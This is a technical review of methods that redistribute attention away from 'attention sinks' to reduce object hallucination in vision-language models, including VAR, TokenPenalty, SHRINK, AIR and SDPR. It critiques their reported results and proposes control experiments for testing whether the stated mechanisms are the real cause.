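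VAR's largest reported gain is on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers to 96 questions. Average scores rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points on every model, for instance from 2.41 to 4.09 on Qwen2-VL-7B. But that model's share of hallucinated answers fell only from 44.1% to 43.5%, a difference of less than one question, so fewer hallucinated answers can't explain the higher scores.

Kang and colleagues also combined VAR with visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy. Contrastive decoding alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score from 85.9 to 87.3, and adding VAR raised it to 87.6.

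### Editing every head breaks the model

When Kang and colleagues applied the redistribution to all heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.0 on POPE, MME and MM-Vet. Guessing would get half of POPE's questions right, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers.

The formula suggests a reason. Suppose an idle head puts .95 of its attention on sinks and .01 on the other image tokens. VAR would multiply those tokens' weights by 58, so a head that had been adding almost nothing would pass on a large amount of image content. With the two filters at their hallucination settings, VAR changes a head only if the non-sink image tokens already hold at least .10 of its attention, so the factor can't exceed 6.4. The filters therefore both select useful heads and exclude those whose attention to a sink keeps their output small.

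The filters make VAR dependent on its sink detector. Ngnawé and colleagues found that a threshold of 20 selects nearly all image tokens as sinks in most of the models they tested. In such a model, the non-sink share is close to zero in every head, so no head qualifies and VAR does nothing. If the detector selects no image tokens, every head that gives 0.2 of its attention to the image qualifies, and VAR moves attention only from text sinks. When running VAR on a new model, it helps to log how many heads qualify and how much attention moves before looking at the scores.

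### Where the attention goes matters

Another ablation took the same share of attention from the sinks but gave it to different tokens. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Attention goes to | POPE F1 | MME | MM-Vet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No redistribution | 85.9 | 1495.5 | 31.1 |
| Text only | 70.3 | 1497.3 | 26.7 |
| Text and image | 86.2 | 1503.9 | 33.5 |
| Image only | 86.5 | 1513.8 | 33.7 |

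Moving attention from the sinks to the text lowered the POPE score by more than 15 points, so the benefit of VAR must come from where the attention goes rather than from reducing attention to the sinks. VAR is therefore mainly a method for attending more to the image, and the sinks are a convenient place to take the attention from. However, giving all of this attention to the image scored only 0.3 points higher on POPE than splitting it between the image and the text.

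### VAR in other papers

Two groups reran VAR as a baseline for their own methods. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call it Vissink in *TokenPenalty*. *Look Clearly Before Answering* reports the other rerun, which used a limit of 64 tokens for the scores below.

| Source | Model | CHAIR_S before | CHAIR_S with VAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 52.4 |
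| Chen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6 | 32.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | InternVL2.5 | 15.4 | 20.2 |

On POPE, Chen and colleagues found that VAR changed LLaVA-1.5's average F1 by −0.4, 0.0 and 0.0 points on the three image sets. Most of the differences in the reruns are small enough to be due to chance, but none of the reruns reproduces the reported improvement. Both groups that reran VAR had an interest in beating it, and its results depend on $\rho$, so a poorly chosen $\rho$ could partly explain why they found no such improvement.

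Zhang and colleagues conclude that VAR suits short answers but harms captions, because it disturbs tokens the model needs to understand the context. Their figures allow a simpler explanation. With VAR, recall rose from 75.2% to 79.1%, while the share of invented objects fell from 15.2% to 14.5%. The captions named more objects, most of them real, which gave each caption more chances to include an invented one. We would expect this if VAR increases attention to the whole image.

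### TokenPenalty's formula and its code

TokenPenalty, also called TokenTruth in the paper, is meant to spread attention more evenly. Its formula multiplies each attention score by $\sigma = 0.9$ and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the two tokens:

$$s'_{ij} = \sigma s_{ij} - m_h\,|i-j|$$

The slope $m_h$ differs between heads. In a layer with 32 heads, it runs from 0.84 down to 0.004.

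This formula would worsen the fading of attention over long distances, which Zhang and colleagues want to counteract. A caption token may be 600 positions away from an image token. At that distance, the penalty would be about 500 in the head with the steepest slope, which leaves the image token with no attention. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, the penalty would be 2.3, which cuts the image token's unnormalized weight by a factor of ten.

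The code printed in the paper instead computes the distance as the position of the attended token minus the position of the attending token, and replaces negative results with zero. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the distance and the penalty are always zero. While the model writes the caption one token at a time, the only remaining effect is the factor of 0.9, which flattens attention slightly, so that a ratio of 5:1 between two patches becomes 4.3:1.

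While the model reads the prompt, the code also masks future tokens after the softmax rather than before it, which is unusual. It first gives each future token a score of zero minus the distance penalty, then sets the token's weight to zero after the softmax. The future tokens, especially the nearest ones, therefore absorb some attention, and the remaining weights sum to less than 1. They act a little like the additional key with a zero value that Gu and colleagues gave their models. If the experiments used this code, the gains can't come from penalizing distant tokens in the image or the earlier text, because the penalty only limits how much attention the future tokens absorb.

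The reported gains are large on LLaVA-1.5, where CHAIR_S fell from 51.0 to 38.0 with no change in recall. They are smaller on newer models, where CHAIR_S fell from 25.4 to 23.6 on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 27.2 to 23.0 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper's two result tables give different baselines for LLaVA-1.5. CHAIR_S is 51.0 in one and 48.0 in the other, and POPE F1 is 79.3 in one and 85.4 in the other. TokenPenalty's gain in POPE F1 is therefore either 7.3 or 1.2 points, depending on which baseline is used.

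### SHRINK edits every key

Changing the ratio between two patches requires changing their own scores. SHRINK, the method from *Beyond the Sink Token*, does this through the keys. It takes the direction of the text sink's key, $u$, and reduces the part of every token's key that lies along it:

$$k'_j = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u$$

Zhang, Martin and colleagues used a similar edit to weaken visual sinks, but applied it only to the sinks. Applying it to all keys changes the ratio between tokens $j$ and $m$ as follows, where $c$ is the scaling factor of the attention scores and $q$ the current query:

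$$\Delta \log\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_m} = -\beta\,c\,(q \cdot u)\,\big((k_j - k_m)\cdot u\big)$$

Suppose that $\beta = 0.3$ and $c\,(q\cdot u) = 2$ for the earlier two patches, with weights of .05 and .01. If the first patch's key has a component of 1 along the sink's direction, its score falls by 0.6. If the second's has a component of −0.5, its score rises by 0.3. The ratio of their weights then drops from 5 to about 2. With the two components swapped, it would rise to about 12. SHRINK therefore favours whichever patch's key has the smaller component along the sink's direction in that head, whether or not that patch is relevant to the question.

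Because the edit treats all keys alike, it is equivalent to reducing the query's component along $u$. An implementation therefore needs only one small change to each query and can leave the stored keys unchanged. SHRINK edits a head if that head gives at least 20% of its attention to the image, or at least 20% to the question and answer options. It starts editing when the model predicts the first answer token.

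Zhu and colleagues tested SHRINK on nine benchmarks, with the model reasoning before it answered. The table shows accuracy on POPE and the average change over all nine.

| Model | POPE before | POPE after | Change on POPE | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.2 | 63.1 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.9 | 81.9 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | 86.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
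| Gemma-3-4B | 84.3 | 84.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |

Only the first two changes on POPE are clearly different from zero. The models with the lowest starting scores gained the most, and gains were larger on questions about spatial relations than on questions about whether an object is present. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's starting score of 61.2% is low for a yes/no test. The scoring counted unfinished and ambiguous answers as wrong, so SHRINK may have helped partly by making the model give complete, clear answers.

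The most useful experiment compares editing all keys with editing only the sink's key, which leaves the ratios of attention among the other tokens unchanged. On a group of five benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 3.9 points with the full edit and 2.4 with the sink-only edit. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 1.5 and 0.6 points respectively, while Gemma-3-4B gained 0.5 with the full edit but lost 0.3 with the sink-only edit. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the two edits performed about equally. Changing the ratios seems to help, but on LLaVA-OneVision-7B the sink-only edit achieved about 60% of the full edit's gain without changing them.

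Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the gain depends on shrinking along the sink's direction in particular. In a separate run over the nine benchmarks, shrinking along that direction improved LLaVA-OneVision by 4.57 points. Shrinking along three random directions produced changes between −0.24 and +0.40, while the direction of an ordinary template token produced +0.14 and the average query direction +2.49. This is better evidence for the stated mechanism than most of these papers offer.

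The amount of attention that moves to the image is a much weaker predictor of accuracy gains. Image attention rose more in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, yet Gemma's accuracy improved less. All the tests had fixed answer options, so they don't show whether SHRINK reduces invented objects in captions.

### Taking attention from ordinary text too

Attention imbalance rectification (AIR), Sun and colleagues' method, has a much larger effect on captions. It edits only 20 heads, chosen by switching off each head in turn and measuring how far the probability of hallucinated words drops. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the 20 heads with the least influence on hallucination.

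When one of the chosen heads gives too much attention to text, AIR multiplies its attention to every text token by 0.1 and to every image token by 3.5. This raises the image's weight relative to the text by a factor of 35. In the head from the VAR example, the image would end up with 95% of the attention, compared with 59% under VAR. The ratio between any two patches stays the same at this stage, so image sinks grow by the same factor as other patches. A second stage then moves all the weights 30% of the way towards their average.

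| Version, on LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 51.8 | 13.7 | 0.83 |
| Second stage only | 48.6 | 12.1 | 0.84 |
| Reweighting only | 32.1 | 9.9 | 0.85 |
| Both | 28.8 | 8.6 | 0.86 |

Reweighting text against image produces most of the improvement, and F1 shows that the improvement didn't come from leaving out real objects. The second stage, which targets sink-like tokens, contributes the least. Sun and colleagues motivate it by observing that a token with excessive attention usually appears within the 15 tokens before a hallucination. As with the counts for OPERA and Shukla and Kira's method, this needs a comparison with how often such tokens appear before real objects.

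AIR also reduced CHAIR_S from 43.0 to 21.3 on MiniGPT-4, from 54.7 to 30.1 on InstructBLIP and from 55.4 to 30.3 on Shikra. Greedy decoding takes 2.8 seconds per caption, and AIR adds about 0.6 seconds.

The main text uses $\lambda$ for the text factor and $\gamma$ for the image factor, but the appendix swaps them. Performance gets worse when the image factor exceeds 12.5, and above 17.5 the model only repeats itself. This resembles what happened when VAR edited every head, and suggests that increasing attention to the image beyond some point harms the model's output.

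### Smoothing isolated peaks

Saliency-driven perceptual realignment (SDPR), from *Look Clearly Before Answering*, tries to distinguish sinks from objects by their shape. In each of several middle layers, it picks the 16 heads whose image attention is most concentrated and finds the five patches that get the most attention across them. In each head, it then replaces each of those five patches' weights with the average over the three-by-three block around the patch.

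The rule reduces a sink's attention weight from .40 to .053 when its neighbours have weights of .01. It reduces the weight of a patch on a large object only from .10 to .082 when its neighbours have weights of .08. The rule works because objects, unlike sinks, usually cover several patches. It will fail on an object that fills only one patch, such as a distant sign, because that patch, like a sink, has a much higher weight than its neighbours.

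After the averaging, SDPR subtracts the smallest image weight from all the others and rescales, which changes the ratios between weights everywhere in the image. If the smallest weight is .005, the ratio between patches weighted .05 and .01 rises from 5:1 to 9:1.

SDPR tends to edit the heads that VAR avoids, since a head that concentrates on a few sinks has a low non-sink share. That may be why the redistribution has so little effect. With a 32-token limit on LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR_S from 10.8 to 10.4, a difference of two captions in 500. Of SDPR's two other components, one reweights the stored keys of the image tokens by their similarity to the question and lowered CHAIR_S to 10.2 on its own. The other, a form of contrastive decoding, lowered it to 8.4 on its own, and all three together lowered it to 7.2. Most of the improvement comes from contrastive decoding, the component that doesn't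 act on sinks, although the paper presents sinks as a central cause of hallucination.

### Steering towards a region

Song and Yoo's Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis (SAGE) is unrelated to Shukla and Kira's SAGE, which checks captions at punctuation marks. Song and Yoo's method is based on the finding that attention in the early and final layers goes to the same image regions regardless of the prompt. To redirect attention, it adds 5 to the scores of image tokens inside a chosen region and subtracts 2 from the scores of those outside.

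This is the only method here that can direct a head's attention to a particular region. The edit multiplies the ratio of the attention weight on a patch inside the region to the weight on a patch outside it by $e^7$, or about 1,100. If the inside patch starts at .01 and the outside patch at .05, the inside patch ends up with about 220 times the weight of the outside one. If a head's attention is split .05 to the region, .30 to the rest of the image and .65 to text, the edit raises the region's share to over 90%.

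The result then depends on whether the region is right. Song and Yoo derive it from one of three vision models: CLIP, ViT or DINOv3. CLIP compares each patch with the question, so its region can depend on what the user asks about. The regions from ViT and DINOv3 are the same for every question, so they seem poorly suited to correcting attention that ignores the prompt. The ViT region also comes from attention inside the encoder, so it could include encoder sinks.

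The method lowers every patch outside the region by 2 points, including sinks, and raises any sinks inside it. Despite its name, it never identifies which patches are sinks.

Song and Yoo apply the edit to one layer at a time and report the best layer's result for each benchmark, which they describe as an upper bound. Even if the edit had no effect, the best of 32 layers would beat the baseline by about two standard errors, assuming their results varied independently. Song and Yoo also report results for a layer fixed in advance, which are the appropriate ones to compare with other methods.

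## Testing whether an intervention works for the reason claimed

A method can reduce hallucination even if the explanation given for it is wrong. If CHAIR falls when VAR moves attention from the sinks to the rest of the image, the reason may be that the sinks were taking attention away from the image. But CHAIR may also have fallen because the captions became shorter, or because the model attends more to the image in a way that has nothing to do with sinks.

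The causal claim has four links, which researchers can test one at a time:

| Link | Test | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sinks take attention from the relevant part of the image | Remove the sinks' pull and see which tokens gain attention | The attention goes to the text sink |
| The object's patches get too little attention | Raise attention to those patches | The answers don't improve |
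| The shortage makes the model invent objects | Lower attention to what the image shows and count the errors | The model invents no more objects than before |
| Moving the attention back corrects the errors | Redistribute it, then take the same amount from other tokens instead | Both versions help equally |

OPERA's claim has the same form, with full stops in the caption in place of image sinks.

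The second link is easier to test with a real object than an invented one, because an annotator can mark the real object's patches. An invented car has no patches of its own, so the shortage has to affect the patches that show what is there instead, such as an empty road.

### Where a sink's attention goes

The most direct test of the first link is the key edit from *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues moved the part of each image sink's key that lies along the text sink's key to the median for image tokens, without changing the value vector:

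$$k'_j = k_j - \left(k_j\cdot\hat{u} - \operatorname*{median}_{m \in \text{image}} k_m\cdot\hat{u}\right)\hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the text sink's key scaled to length 1. If $\hat{u}$ is (0, 1) and the median component is 1, a sink's key of (0.6, 4.2) becomes (0.6, 1). The researchers left a layer unedited if more than 2% of its image tokens had keys aligned with the text sink's, because the alignment was then a property of the whole image rather than of a few sinks.

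The table shows the effect on V\* in the four full-attention models with strong sinks, and in InternVL3-8B, which has almost none. The KL divergence measures how far the edit shifted the predicted probabilities of the first answer token.

| Model | Text sink's share of attention | Most-attended image token lies on the object | Same answer | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | .57 → .67 | 0% → 47% | 99% | .004 |
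| Qwen3-VL-4B | .54 → .68 | 0% → 41% | 98% | .003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | .44 → .65 | 0% → 72% | 94% | .001 |
| Pixtral-12B | .40 → .51 | 0% → 16% | 97% | .002 |
| InternVL3-8B | .50 → .50 | 59%, unchanged | 97% | .001 |

The freed attention went to the text sink, so attention to the object did not change. The object often became the most-attended part of the image only because the sinks there no longer received more attention than it did. Accuracy changed by at most three points.

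The softmax helps explain why so little attention reached the object. When some tokens in a head lose their weight, the weights of all the others grow by the same factor. Suppose a head gives .57 of its attention to the text sink, .15 to image sinks, .01 to the object and .27 to everything else. If the image sinks lost all their weight, the text sink would rise to .67 and the object to only .012. An image sink can take much attention from an object only in a head where the object's weight is already comparable to the text sink's.

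A KL divergence of .001 is very small. For a question with two possible answers, it corresponds to a probability moving from 70% to about 72%, and .004 corresponds to a move from 70% to 74%. In InternVL3-8B, 3% of the answers changed even though the edit selected fewer than one token per image, which gives a sense of the noise. But numerical noise doesn't fully explain the shifts in the other models. When InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B reasoned at length, the edit shifted their predictions about ten times as much as switching to another implementation of attention did.

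Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from HR-Bench 4K and 8K. The text sink's share of attention again rose by .10 to .21 in these four models, and accuracy changed by at most one point. HR-Bench doesn't mark the objects, so this test couldn't measure whether the objects gained attention.

### Forcing the attention onto the image

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the attention can't return to the text sink. While the model read the prompt, they took the attention weight on the image sinks in every layer and spread it over the other image tokens in proportion to the weight each already had. One version did this in every head, and another only in heads that gave more than half their attention to the image.

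Attention to the object rose up to 2.6-fold in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models with either version. The extra attention affected the predictions, since 3% to 11% of answers changed and the KL divergence was between .01 and .09. A divergence of .09 is like a probability moving from 70% to about 86%. But the changes must have turned right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse.

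Both models got more than a quarter of the V\* questions wrong, so there was room for improvement. If many of those errors came from too little attention to the object, doubling that attention should have corrected some of them. This result is the best evidence against the second and fourth links, at least for this kind of question.

The test isn't conclusive, because the edit raised attention to the background by the same factor as attention to the object. The sinks hold about 70% of the in-image attention in Qwen3-VL-8B's strongest sink layer, so moving all of it to the other patches multiplies each of their weights there by about 3.3. V\* includes boxes around the objects, so a stronger test would raise attention only inside the box.

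Editing every head did no harm in this experiment, but it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score to zero in the VAR paper. A likely reason is that VAR also takes weight from the text sink. A head that is idle because it attends to the text sink stays idle if only the image sinks lose weight.

### From V\* to captions

These experiments mostly used short answers about small objects that are in the photograph. Zhang and colleagues also report a caption score for each model under the key edit, but they didn't count invented objects or ask POPE's questions about absent ones, so the experiments don't test the third link. A model could attend to a sign closely enough to read its colour and still invent a car near the end of a long description.

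The models also differ from those in most hallucination papers. None of the tests used LLaVA-1.5, in which AIR greatly reduced invented objects by giving the image more weight relative to the text. Gemma 4 is also an exception, because the key edit hardly weakened its sinks but shifted Gemma-4-12B's predictions on V\* by a KL divergence of 0.53.

Qwen3-VL-4B would be a good model for testing both edits, since Ngnawé and colleagues found that it produces massive activations on image tokens for 75% of COCO images. A researcher could caption 500 images with the unedited model, with the key edit and with the forced redistribution, then compare how often the captions invent objects (CHAIR) and how many of the real objects they mention (recall). If the image sinks cause invented objects by taking attention from the rest of the image, the forced redistribution should reduce them. The key edit should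 make little difference, because it returns the attention to the text sink.

### A removal test for punctuation

Huang and colleagues report no equivalent test for columns on full stops, and none of the other studies described so far seems to include one. OPERA's penalty and rollback both change the words of the caption, so neither shows what would happen if the same caption had no column.

Such a test could use captions the model has already written. For each invented object that follows a strong column, the researcher would feed the model the caption up to that object and record the object's probability. They would then lower the attention scores for the full stop until it received only as much attention as an ordinary word, without changing its value vector, and record the probability again.

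Three comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

- the same edit before correctly named objects
- an edit that removes the same amount of attention from ordinary words at a similar distance
- an edit that lowers the full stop's scores and also stops the freed attention from going to the first token of the prompt

The last comparison matters because the freed attention may go to the text sink here too. If "cars" becomes less likely only when that attention goes to the image, the benefit comes from attending to the image, and removing the column alone isn't enough.

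The key edit may not work on full stops. It depends on the full stop's key pointing in the same direction as the text sink's key, which may not be true if the full stop serves as a summary. Directly lowering the attention scores avoids this problem.

### Masking sinks inside another method

*Vision-Language Introspection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence. Its method, VLI, compares the model's predictions with and without the image. Where the two differ strongly, it finds the image region behind the prediction, using only the attention heads that located objects best on a set of labelled images. It then paints over that region in one copy of the image and everything else in another, and uses the difference between the resulting hidden states to steer the model towards the region.

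Liu and colleagues added explicit sink masking to VLI and found almost no difference. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 45.63% to 45.58% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 34.38% to 34.32% for Qwen3-VL. POPE accuracy and F1 changed by at most 0.07 points. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, so one answer changes the rate by about a percentage point. A difference of 0.05 points could appear only in an average over about twenty runs and is safest treated as zero.

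They conclude that choosing the right heads already filters out the sinks. When they averaged over all heads instead, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate rose to 52.14%. This shows that the choice of heads matters, but it doesn't show that sinks are the reason. To test that, the mask could be added to the all-heads version. If sinks explain the 6.5-point increase, masking them should reverse most of it.

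The experiment provides little evidence about whether sinks cause hallucination, because Liu and colleagues never added the mask to the base model on its own. The number of tokens the mask removed is also worth checking. Their formula divides a token's largest sink-dimension value by the vector's Euclidean norm, whereas Kang's score divides it by the root mean square. With 4,096 dimensions, Kang's threshold of 20 corresponds to about 0.31 on Liu's scale. Because Liu's score cannot exceed 1, anyone who reused the threshold of 20 would mask no tokens and find no effect.

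### Shorter captions and fewer objects

A method can lower CHAIR_S by making the model name fewer objects. Suppose each object in a caption independently has a 10% chance of being invented. A caption with six objects then has a 47% chance of containing an invented one, and a caption with five has a 41% chance. Leaving out one object lowers CHAIR_S by six points, more than OPERA's gain over beam search on LLaVA-1.5, even though the model is no more accurate about any object.

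A researcher can control for this by listing the objects named in each of an image's two captions and cutting the longer list to the length of the shorter one. If one caption names eight objects and the other six, the researcher counts only the first six from each.

Huang and colleagues didn't match captions in this way, but one of their tests limited output to 64 tokens. Most detailed descriptions run longer than that, so the limit comes close to matching length. OPERA still beat beam search on all four models in this test, so shorter text can't explain the whole gain.

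OPERA probably named fewer objects. With the 64-token limit on LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell by 24% relative to beam search, but the share of objects that were invented fell by only 12%. On Shikra, the reductions were 30% and 8%. If invented objects became rarer in step with the captions that contain them, OPERA's captions named about 14% fewer objects on LLaVA-1.5 and 24% fewer on Shikra. These are rough estimates from published averages, and counting the objects would be better. Naming fewer objects doesn't fully explain the reductions, though, because OPERA had a slightly higher F1 in Jiang and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5.

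VAR has the opposite problem, because its captions named more objects in the TokenPenalty rerun. Comparing methods at the same number of named objects could make VAR look better than its CHAIR_S suggests.

### Help from beam search

Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding and beam search as baselines, which separates the effect of beam search from that of OPERA. On InstructBLIP with a 64-token limit, CHAIR_S fell from 30.0 with greedy decoding to 21.4 with beam search and 16.6 with OPERA. Beam search accounts for nearly two thirds of the total improvement.

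OPERA's evaluation also included DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of earlier layers. With long captions on InstructBLIP, DoLa lowered CHAIR_S from 58.8 to 48.4 and OPERA lowered it to 46.4, so DoLa achieved most of OPERA's gain without using attention columns. On the other three models, DoLa did no better than greedy decoding.

Ordinary beam search still isn't a complete control for OPERA, because rollback gives the model extra chances to write a sentence. A fairer baseline would return to randomly chosen full stops as often as OPERA rolls back, and exclude the same number of candidate words. VAR doesn't change the decoding rule, so beam search can't explain its gains if the edited and unedited runs use the same rule.

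### More weight on the image in general

Redistributing attention from sinks both takes weight from the sinks and adds weight to the image. A researcher can test whether the source matters by adding the same weight to the image but taking it from somewhere other than the sinks.

In the head used earlier to illustrate VAR, ordinary image patches rose from .25 to .55 of the attention. A control could raise them to the same .55 but take the weight from all the other tokens in proportion:

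| Tokens | Before | VAR | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text sink | .40 | .16 | .24 |
| Image sinks | .10 | .04 | .06 |
| Ordinary image patches | .25 | .55 | .55 |
| Other text | .25 | .25 | .15 |

If both versions reduce hallucination equally, it doesn't matter that VAR takes the weight from sinks. If VAR does better, leaving the other text alone helps.

The ablation by Kang and colleagues varied only where the attention weight went, so it doesn't show whether it matters where the weight came from. HAVAE and AIR give some reason to doubt that it does, because both had large effects on captions while strengthening attention to the image sinks.

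The forced redistribution by Zhang and colleagues moves attention weight only within the image, so it tests the effect of the sinks while keeping the layer's total attention to the image the same. Higher accuracy would have suggested that the sinks themselves contribute to errors, but accuracy didn't change.

### Settings chosen on the test images

If researchers compare several settings on a set of images and report the best score on those same images, chance alone will produce some apparent improvement. When each score varies randomly by about 1.5 points, the best of five equally good settings will score about 1.7 points above their average.

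Huang and colleagues varied four of OPERA's settings, apparently on the same images they used for the main results, because the default settings have identical scores in both sets of results. Tuning probably explains little of OPERA's gain, since they used the same defaults for all four models, and these weren't the best settings for any of them. A scaling factor of 60 instead of 50 would have lowered the average CHAIR_S over the four models from 38.4 to 37.2. Tuning is more of a concern for VAR, because its gains are small and its reported scores include the questions used to tune it.

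To test SHRINK, Zhu and colleagues chose the strength of the edit on one set of questions and reported accuracy on another, keeping questions about the same POPE image in the same set. They also tried a single strength for every model and benchmark. LLaVA-OneVision-7B then gained 3.9 points instead of 5.1, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained slightly more than it had with separately chosen strengths. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on choosing a strength for each benchmark.

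### Edits of the same size elsewhere

Any disturbance can change a model's answers, and some improve them by accident. The control is therefore an equally large edit unrelated to sinks. Matching the sizes of the two edits is harder than it sounds, as SHRINK's comparison of directions shows.

Zhu and colleagues removed the same fraction of each key's component along several directions. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing it along the text sink's direction raised accuracy by 3.55 points, while removing it along random directions changed accuracy by between −0.76 and +0.41 points. But the random edits were only about a sixth as large. This model's keys and queries have 128 dimensions, so the typical cosine between a query and a random direction is about .07, compared with .43 for the text sink's direction.

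The average query direction is a better control, because its cosine with the queries is .75 and removing it makes a larger edit than removing the text sink's direction. Removing it raised accuracy by 2.33 points, and removing the average key direction raised it by 2.26. Removing the text sink's direction works best, but removing either of these other shared directions achieves nearly two thirds of that gain. Removing a shared direction doesn't always help, since removing the strongest axis of variation among the keys lowered accuracy by 5.03 points.

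Huang and colleagues ran no control of this kind for OPERA. A simple one would be to calculate the penalties for the 25 candidates as usual, then shuffle them among the candidates before subtracting them from the logits. The penalties would keep their sizes but no longer depend on which candidate attends to the column. If CHAIR falls just as far, OPERA works by pushing the model away from its preferred words.

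In the masking experiment behind VAR, Kang and colleagues compared masking sink tokens with masking an equal number of random image tokens, but a random token usually receives far less attention than a sink. A control for redistribution therefore needs to take attention from many random tokens to move the same total.

### Models and images without sinks

A method that works by correcting image sinks should have no effect on a model that has none. InternVL3-8B is a useful test case because its sinks hold only 2% of the in-image attention.

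Zhang and colleagues used the model this way to test a practical use for the key edit. When a model becomes uncertain during its reasoning, their method crops the most-attended region from the original photograph and shows the model the crop. They compared crops chosen using the ordinary attention map with crops chosen using a map cleaned by the key edit. Across 28 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the ordinary map and 4.1 points with the cleaned one. Cleaning therefore added 1.2 points, and the rest of the gain came from showing the model a crop.

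The difference came from the models with sinks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, on the V\* questions where the method inserted a crop, the crop from the ordinary map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the cleaned map. For InternVL3-8B, the two maps gave almost the same crops and the same gain of 5.8 points. Sinks can thus cause errors in a program that reads the attention map even if they don't cause errors in the model itself. Zhang and colleagues didn't test crops inserted at random moments, so the results don't show that waiting for uncertainty helps.

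SHRINK's result on InternVL3-8B is a weak control. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks changed by only −0.03 points, but that average combines a gain of 2.6 points on MMStar and a loss of 3.4 on WhatsUp, both larger than chance would normally produce. With greedy decoding, accuracy fell by 1.2 points over five benchmarks. InternVL3-8B also has the kind of sink that matters for SHRINK, which edits along the text sink's key. That sink takes 62% of the question's attention, so there was no reason to expect SHRINK to do nothing.

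The same caution applies to VAR, which also takes attention weight from text sinks. A researcher using InternVL3-8B as a control would have to restrict VAR to image sinks. They would also have to identify those sinks by the attention they receive, because Kang's threshold of 20 selects nearly every image token in many models. If this restricted version of VAR still reduces hallucination in InternVL3-8B, the gain can't come from image sinks.

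Comparing images within one model avoids differences in training and architecture. Ngnawé and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B produces massive activations on image tokens for only 13% of COCO images. A method that works by correcting such tokens should reduce hallucination on those images and barely change it on the other 87%. One group may be easier to describe than the other, so the comparison should use each group's change in score from the unedited model.
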